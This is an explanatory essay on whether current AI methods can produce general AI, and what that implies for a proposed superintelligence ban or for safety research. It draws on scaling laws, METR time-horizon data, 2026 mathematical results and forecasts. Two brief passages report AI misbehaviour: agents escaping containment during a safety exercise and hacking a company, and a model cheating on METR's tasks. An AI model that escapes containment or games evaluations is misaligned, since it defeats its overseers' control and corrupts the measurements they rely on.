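# Whether Known Techniques Can Produce Strong General AI, and What That Means for a Ban or for Safety Research

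## What has to be decided, and the terms it turns on

Strong general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs at or above human level across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and experts disagree about whether the methods those companies use today can produce it. Legislators, research funders and voters have to choose what to support before anyone settles that disagreement. Funders must decide whether research on making such systems safe is worth paying for now, and legislators must decide whether to permit, delay or forbid the systems.

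US legislators already have a specific bill to decide on. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence", though it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Citizens can decide whether to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement dates from October 2025, according to *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

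Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Opponents doubt that there is anything to ban. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answered Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in an April 2026 lecture that human-like intelligence needs a new approach (Brown University (2026), *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*).

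### The terms

Definitions of "human-level" AI differ over which humans to compare it with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, collects the competing definitions. Language models drafted most of the text, and the four researchers checked it. One definition compares AI with a typical member of a profession, another with a well-educated adult, and another with the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A system could pass the easiest of these tests years before the hardest, so the claim that today's methods will never produce AGI can be false under one definition and true under another. In exercises from 2024 that the review cites, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the time they thought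 they had.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a measurable definition. It takes the well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each ability counts for 10 percent of a score, and 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 57 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent with nothing for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

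Some researchers reject the whole family of definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less to a legislator, who needs to know how machines compare with people at the work people do.

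Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is roughly how the Future of Life Institute uses the word. The bill sets a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, says the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that matches humans is strong general AI, so the ban would include it, and "a broad range" is looser than "nearly all". Cappelletti reports the threshold as exceeding human ability, which would make the ban narrower. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits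 the bill would ban. On that reading, the law would apply to present systems, and whom it affects would depend little on forecasts about AGI.

"Strong AI" also has an older meaning in philosophy. John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Strong general AI is defined only by what a machine can do. A machine could do every kind of desk work without an inner life, and computers might still be able to design a weapon or run a company even if someone proved that they understand nothing.

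The policy terms need the same care:

- Safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, measuring their dangers and limiting the harm they can do.
- A total ban is a legal prohibition, without a set end, on developing strong general AI or superintelligence anywhere.
- A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development, which ends at a date or when a condition holds.
- Conditional permission allows more capable systems only after the developer shows an independent authority that they are safe.

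Real proposals mix these. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and then require federal approval before deployment. It would amount to a total ban only if the international agreements it directs the government to seek were also reached. The Future of Life Institute's statement falls between a ban and a pause. It sets no end date, but it would allow the prohibition to end once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

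### How developers build a current system

Known techniques are the methods in use by December 2026. Developers usually combine four of them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer shows a vast amount of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions the network can continue almost any passage, and doing that well takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scaling means using more computation, more data and a larger network without changing the basic method. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train leading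 models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, such as fixing a program or answering a question, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check scores the result. Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find methods that were not in its training text. The common description of AI as a text imitator fits pre-training much better than this stage.

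Reasoning at run time happens after training, when someone uses the system. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, checks them, and tries another approach if one fails. It uses more computation on harder questions, which can improve its answers without changing the network.

The last ingredient is agent software, an ordinary program wrapped around the model. It gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, such as a web search or a computer command, then returns the result and prompts it for the next action. It can also save notes to files and run many copies of the model at once.

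In 2020, a researcher who spoke of known techniques for building general AI meant mainly scaled pre-training. Reinforcement learning was already established, but developers had not yet combined it with large language models at close to today's scale, and run-time reasoning and agent software were at most experiments. So two people can disagree about "known techniques" just because one means the techniques of 2020 and the other means those of 2026. Someone who said in 2020 that scaled pre-training would not be enough may have been right, but a legislator can learn little from that about the combination of techniques now in use.

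Specifying a date for "known techniques" does not remove every disagreement. The optimists in Sarma and colleagues' account already include tool use and step-by-step reasoning in the methods they expect to succeed, but LeCun objects to the language model at the center of those methods. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he grants that such models are useful and outdo people at translating and some programming work, but he sees no route from them to human-level intelligence.

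### Possibility, sufficiency and timing

Someone who says AGI "isn't coming" may mean that no machine could ever have general intelligence, that present methods cannot produce it, or that it is a long way off. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Few participants deny that strong general AI is possible in principle. Human brains are physical systems that do intellectual work, which suggests that some machine could do it too. Kaplan objects in the Persuasion essay that intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than weight, so comparing machines with people is pointless. Defining general AI by the tasks it can do avoids most of this problem. An engineer can check whether a system finds software flaws as well as a specialist does without measuring anyone's intelligence. Sarma and colleagues add that a target of "all tasks at human expert level"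 stays coherent even if machines reach it in some fields long before others, although this unevenness makes it hard to tell how far they are from the target.

Sufficiency is the narrower question of whether known techniques, improved and scaled, can reach strong general AI. LeCun answers no, but that does not settle when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while adding that it could take much longer. His view that language models will not get there therefore does not imply that human-level AI is more than a lifetime away. Known techniques might also be sufficient and still take decades if chips, electricity or money ran short.

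Claims about timing also depend on which event they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that develops it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Researchers in surveys also give dates decades apart when the target is worded differently.

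### The four cases

For policy purposes, expert opinion falls into four cases. The table lists each case with the nearest position in Sarma and colleagues' classification and the dates they gave for that position in early 2026.

| Case | What would be true | Nearest position in Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known techniques suffice | Scaling and steady refinement of present methods reach strong general AI | "Scaling maximalists": late 2020s to early 2030s |
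| 2. Known techniques suffice once a component is added | Present methods lack something specific, and researchers find it | "Paradigm shift advocates", nearer end: mid-2030s to 2040s |
| 3. Strong general AI requires a different method that needs little computation | Present methods stall, and the one that works runs on modest hardware | No direct counterpart |
| 4. Strong general AI is out of reach for decades | No method, old or new, gets there before about mid-century | "Paradigm shift advocates", skeptical end: 2050s or later |

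The line between the first two cases is blurry, as long-term memory shows. Agent software lets a model keep notes and reread them. Some would count that as enough memory, which puts them nearer the first case. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and suggest replacing them with a real component, such as a module that keeps adjusting the network as it gains experience. Anyone who thinks such a module is necessary is in the second case.

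The third case has no row in Sarma and colleagues' table because they do not sort new methods by the computation they need. That distinction matters to a regulator because giant data centers are hard to hide, while a method that ran on a few ordinary machines would leave little to inspect. A new method that still needed giant data centers would therefore pose much the same regulatory problem as the second case. The computation needed for a given capability can also fall as methods improve. This is called algorithmic progress, and it can make a once expensive system cheap to build.

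### The argument in dispute

Doubts about feasibility enter the policy debate through an argument with three steps:

1. Strong general AI is unlikely with known techniques.
2. So safety research has little to work on, because the systems it is meant to make safe do not exist and will work differently from today's.
3. So the only serious choices are a total ban or nothing.

LeCun is the best-known defender of the first step, and has illustrated the second with a comparison to jet engines. The move from the first step to the second relies on an unstated assumption that transfer is low, where transfer is the degree to which safety research on one kind of AI remains useful for another. If transfer is high, work on present systems keeps much of its value even when a new method replaces them. The move also relies on the assumption that present systems do not themselves need safety research.

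The third step relies on the point that a law cannot single out the line of research that leads to strong general AI if nobody knows which line that is. For this reason, a commenter in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, an older online debate, doubted that anyone could stop AGI research without stopping all AI research. Kaplan argues similarly that the only effective ban would stop all related research and pull the leading systems from the market. Those who fear the outcome most may accept a ban that broad, while others may conclude that a ban is premature and take the question no further.

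But even people who share these doubts don't have to choose between a ban and doing nothing. Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. In their table, Sarma and colleagues recommend that people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits govern narrow AI and avoid overpreparing.

Critics of the argument reply that AI well short of strong general AI can already do serious harm. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Critics also reply that a worldwide halt would be so hard to enforce, because rival governments would suspect each other of secret work, that a country that made no other preparations might end up with no protection.

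## Checking the evidence that known techniques are enough

The argument for "a ban or nothing" assumes that known techniques are unlikely to produce strong general AI. People who reject this assumption cite the steady returns from scaling, the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, AI's work in mathematics and software in 2026, and its contribution to AI research. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, so it matters who made each measurement.

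### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The lower the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the larger its penalty. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a one-in-two chance and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model's loss is the average penalty over a large body of text.

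As developers train with more computation, loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers often write as a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the training computation in FLOP and L is the loss. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A and α from smaller training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an α of roughly 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If α is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times the computation.

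A millionfold increase would take only six years at the growth rate given in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for spending on it and 3 for algorithmic progress. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors held, a millionfold increase would take about nine years.

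The power law lets a developer predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones. Genewein and colleagues find that such laws are highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. These laws are good evidence against the view that pre-training will suddenly stop improving.

They are much weaker evidence about general ability. Most fragments of text are easy to predict, such as a comma or the end of a common word, and the fragment that decides whether a proof succeeds counts no more than these. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning more place names without reasoning any better. Ability can also jump while loss barely changes. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 90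 percent. The formula doesn't give the loss at which a model could run a company or do original physics. It also covers only pre-training, and the recent gains in coding and mathematics owe a lot to reinforcement learning.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that scaling a single model will not be enough. In their version of the power law, error falls with model size P as

$$\mathcal{E}(P) \approx C\,P^{-\kappa/d}$$

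where C is now a constant that depends on the task, κ measures how smooth the task is, and d is the number of dimensions along which it really varies. A large d makes the exponent small, so a bigger model gains less on complicated tasks. They conclude that a system of specialized agents, with a router that sends each task to the right one, would learn far more efficiently. Their comparison is generous to the agents, since it assumes a nearly perfect router and a single model that cannot exploit the structure of the tasks. Even if they are right, agent software is already a known technique, so their result would count only against scaled pre-training on its own.

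### How long a task AI can complete

The most cited measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues proposed rating a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

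$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 50 percent horizon, h, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a tenth of h if β is 0.6. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours might therefore be fairly dependable only on tasks of one to three hours. These lengths measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

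The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to a review on emptysqua.re, it rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. It found a similar doubling time over the whole period, 196 days, but shorter ones for recent models: 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

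Models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her March follow-up, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), describes her software forecasts as much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and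 more than 270 if cheating counted as success.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version of the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

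A simple extrapolation starts from a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each of the three doubling times. It assumes that the chosen rate holds, that longer tasks are the same kind as METR's, and that success half the time is good enough.

| Doubling time | Tasks of a working month (167 hours) | Tasks of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | late 2027 |
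| 131 days (trend since 2023) | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | early 2028 | early 2030 |

The projected date depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. With the 131-day doubling time, the horizon reaches one month in August 2026 if its true value in February was 66 hours, and in late 2027 if it was 5.3 hours.

Exponential growth in any finite system eventually slows, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to extend the trend on this chart indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computation, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The author still took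 the current rate as a sign that AGI might be about three years away.

Statisticians have also tested the chart. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are barely easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years may reflect the scale more than improvement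 in the models, but this does not explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

Reading a benchmark as a measure of general ability is a more serious mistake. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so they resemble work for a new contractor more than for an employee who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, a steep line on a chart does not establish that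 ability is rising steeply.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam tested projections rather than METR's direct measurements, so the comparison doesn't refute METR's data. But it does make the dates in the table above look early as estimates of when AI can do a month of ordinary office work.

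### The mathematics and software of 2026

Benchmarks can mislead because developers train for them and test questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Unsolved problems are better tests in this respect because they have no known answers that could leak.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge contributed substantially, guiding the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near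 the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People appear to have contributed less to solving the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model built a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes people's role as checking the result. It reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

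In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

AI agents have rewritten large software projects under engineers' supervision. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer directed Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of that work and put the AI bill at about $120,000.

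All of this came from language models, agent software and automatic checkers, without any new kind of AI. It refutes the claim that such systems can only repeat what people have written. It also removes one popular reason for thinking strong general AI is decades away: the belief that machines would need a new paradigm before they could do original research in any field.

The results are also all easy to check. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and engineers can compare a rewritten program with the old one. Genewein and colleagues list an AI's discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, which can be checked easily as well. Reinforcement learning works best in such fields because an automatic check can score millions of attempts. A decision about which research program to fund may take ten years to prove right or wrong, so it offers almost nothing to train on.

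Success in checkable fields should therefore not count as evidence about uncheckable ones. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These small samples of judgment do not establish a permanent limit. The division between checkable and uncheckable work is also not clean, since a mathematician needs judgment to choose a promising line of attack, and so presumably does a model that finds a long proof. But AI's mathematical results in 2026 are not enough to support the claim that AI will soon do "nearly all intellectual tasks", because so many of those tasks have no checker.

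A company also has no reason to announce the problems its model worked on for weeks without solving, so published successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

### AI's part in AI research

AI research matters more than other fields because AI could help find what known techniques lack. In the second of the four cases, they lack a component, such as a form of long-term memory. If AI can do a good part of the search for that component, the search could finish much sooner than the past pace of research suggests. The same is true of the third case, in which the missing method needs little computation. A person can agree with LeCun that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and still expect human-level AI soon, because language models may help build the systems that replace them.

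Anthropic told investors in October that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, though. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate was based on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain if people believed that its product improves itself.

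OpenAI gives a similar account. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) adds that, by the company's count, agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, which suggests that he isn't only trying to promote the product.

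Later figures from OpenAI look more modest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents complete without help 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. The 46 percent figure implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own research, well below the horizon measured on METR's benchmark months earlier.

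METR, an outside group, tried to measure AI's effect on progress itself by examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out the main calculation. Anthropic combines many tests into a single score, and since October 2025 that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026, and stressed how uncertain the guess was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

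Two things weaken this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Also, most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and checkable answers, so the score could rise twice as fast without a matching gain in judgment.

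A small experiment avoids the secrecy. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable than a company's statistics about itself. But it is a pilot on one task, and again one whose result can be measured with a clock.

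### The forecasts of autumn 2026

Forecasters used this evidence to bring their dates forward, though they were not all forecasting the same event. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", made the boldest revision in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports a date from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports odds from Legg, who co-founded the company.

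| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
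| Legg | Minimal AGI: an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do | 65 percent before 2028, provisionally |

Legg's event is the easiest version of strong general AI to achieve, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is more capable than that version requires. A Superhuman AI Researcher might not be strong general AI, because it needs to excel at only one profession. Both AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a legislator cannot use them to predict what would happen under a pause.

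Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI and competes for investment and staff. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, but it isn't neutral either, because Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, and forecasts that strong general AI will arrive soon make a pause seem more urgent.

Their record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates and conceded that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, amounts to full automation of coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,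 2026). Less than three months later, they made the jump to 2027.

METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is roughly 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November. Some of their methods then extend recent trends in a straight line, while others assume that automation speeds up further automation. Most of the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher fall between February 2027 and mid-2028.

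This forecast moved a long way because of a single surprising measurement, which deserves as much scrutiny as the forecast itself. At the low end of METR's alternative calculations, progress is only 1.1 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would then be under a tenth of the current pace, and there would be little speedup to explain.

AI researchers give much later dates in surveys. In the largest recent survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labor only in 2116. Most respondents don't run AI companies, which counts in the survey's favor. But they answered in 2023, before developers had combined large language models with reinforcement learning at today's scale, and their 2047 date was already 13 years earlier than the previous survey's. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what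 the same people would say after the results of 2026.

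## Checking the evidence that something essential is missing

People who doubt that known techniques are enough often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. The figure still circulates as news, and *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated it in October 2026. The article also included a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo had made in January, although in April he had changed his date for automated coding to an earlier one.

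The researchers were judging scaling, which is only one part of known techniques. A researcher who expects someone to add a missing component, such as long-term memory, by 2028 should answer "unlikely" but may still expect AGI soon. The phrase "current approaches" is also out of date. In March 2025 the first models that reasoned at length before answering were about six months old, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning and agents. The survey is good evidence that researchers didn't think larger versions of the models they knew would be enough. It is weak evidence about the methods of December 2026 and no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

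In a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of November 2025, experts estimated the chances of milestones instead. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. AI has since solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems, the Riemann hypothesis, 14 years before that date. An expert who was wrong about mathematics may still be right about work that is harder to check. But opinions from 2025 are weak evidence now, and the reasons behind them matter more.

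The best-known reasons to think something essential is missing come from Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Steven Byrnes. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to build the alternatives they recommend, so they have a commercial interest, as do the companies that sell language models.

### What a child sees and a model reads

LeCun's most quoted argument compares two quantities of data. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is nearly all the text publicly available online. Each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports the sum from a recent interview. With the higher token count, it is:

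$$30 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 90\ \text{terabytes}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 2\ \text{megabytes} \approx 115\ \text{terabytes}$$

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems have to learn to understand the real world.

The inputs to this calculation have varied widely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun put the text at 20 terabytes and the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the model. In another version, quoted in the blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the nerve carries one megabyte a second, so the child receives about 60 terabytes and the model 100. LeCun drew the same conclusion both times, so it can't depend on the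 ratio.

Even equal quantities of data would not prove much. Successive frames of video are nearly identical, so a terabyte of video contains far less new information than a terabyte of text. LeCun agrees that visual data is redundant but considers it dense with information about how the world works, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. People blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence without any of this visual data. They still touch, hear and move, so their example is evidence only against the need for visual data, and physical experience of some kind may still be necessary.

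LeCun has a better argument, which is about the kind of data. Writers rarely describe how a dropped bottle falls, because their readers already know. The obvious remedy is to train on video, but LeCun explains why the method used for language models fails there. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame. If the system must instead produce a single frame, and training penalizes the squared error of each pixel, its best strategy is to output the average of all the frames that could follow. When a ball might roll left or right, that average shows a faint ball on each side.

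LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the pixels. In its simplest form, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

where x is the video so far and y is what follows. E is a network that turns video into a short list of numbers, and P predicts the list for y from the list for x. E can keep the fall of the bottle and leave out the droplets, which nobody could predict. Developers have to add a rule that stops E from giving every video the same list, because that would bring the loss to zero without teaching the system anything.

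Some evidence suggests that this approach is efficient. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on October 29. They report that a small model given the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If this holds up, it is a large gain, but a system must still turn that picture into designs, plans or arguments before it can do people's work.

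Developers of leading models train them on images as well as text, and also use reinforcement learning. LeCun replies that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of what matters. As evidence, he points out that no car can drive itself everywhere, no robot can keep house, and no machine can do what a cat can. These failures are real, but they are failures of physical skill, and a machine could do nearly all intellectual tasks without being able to keep house. His argument counts against known techniques only to the extent that intellectual work depends on physical intuition, as parts of engineering and medicine do.

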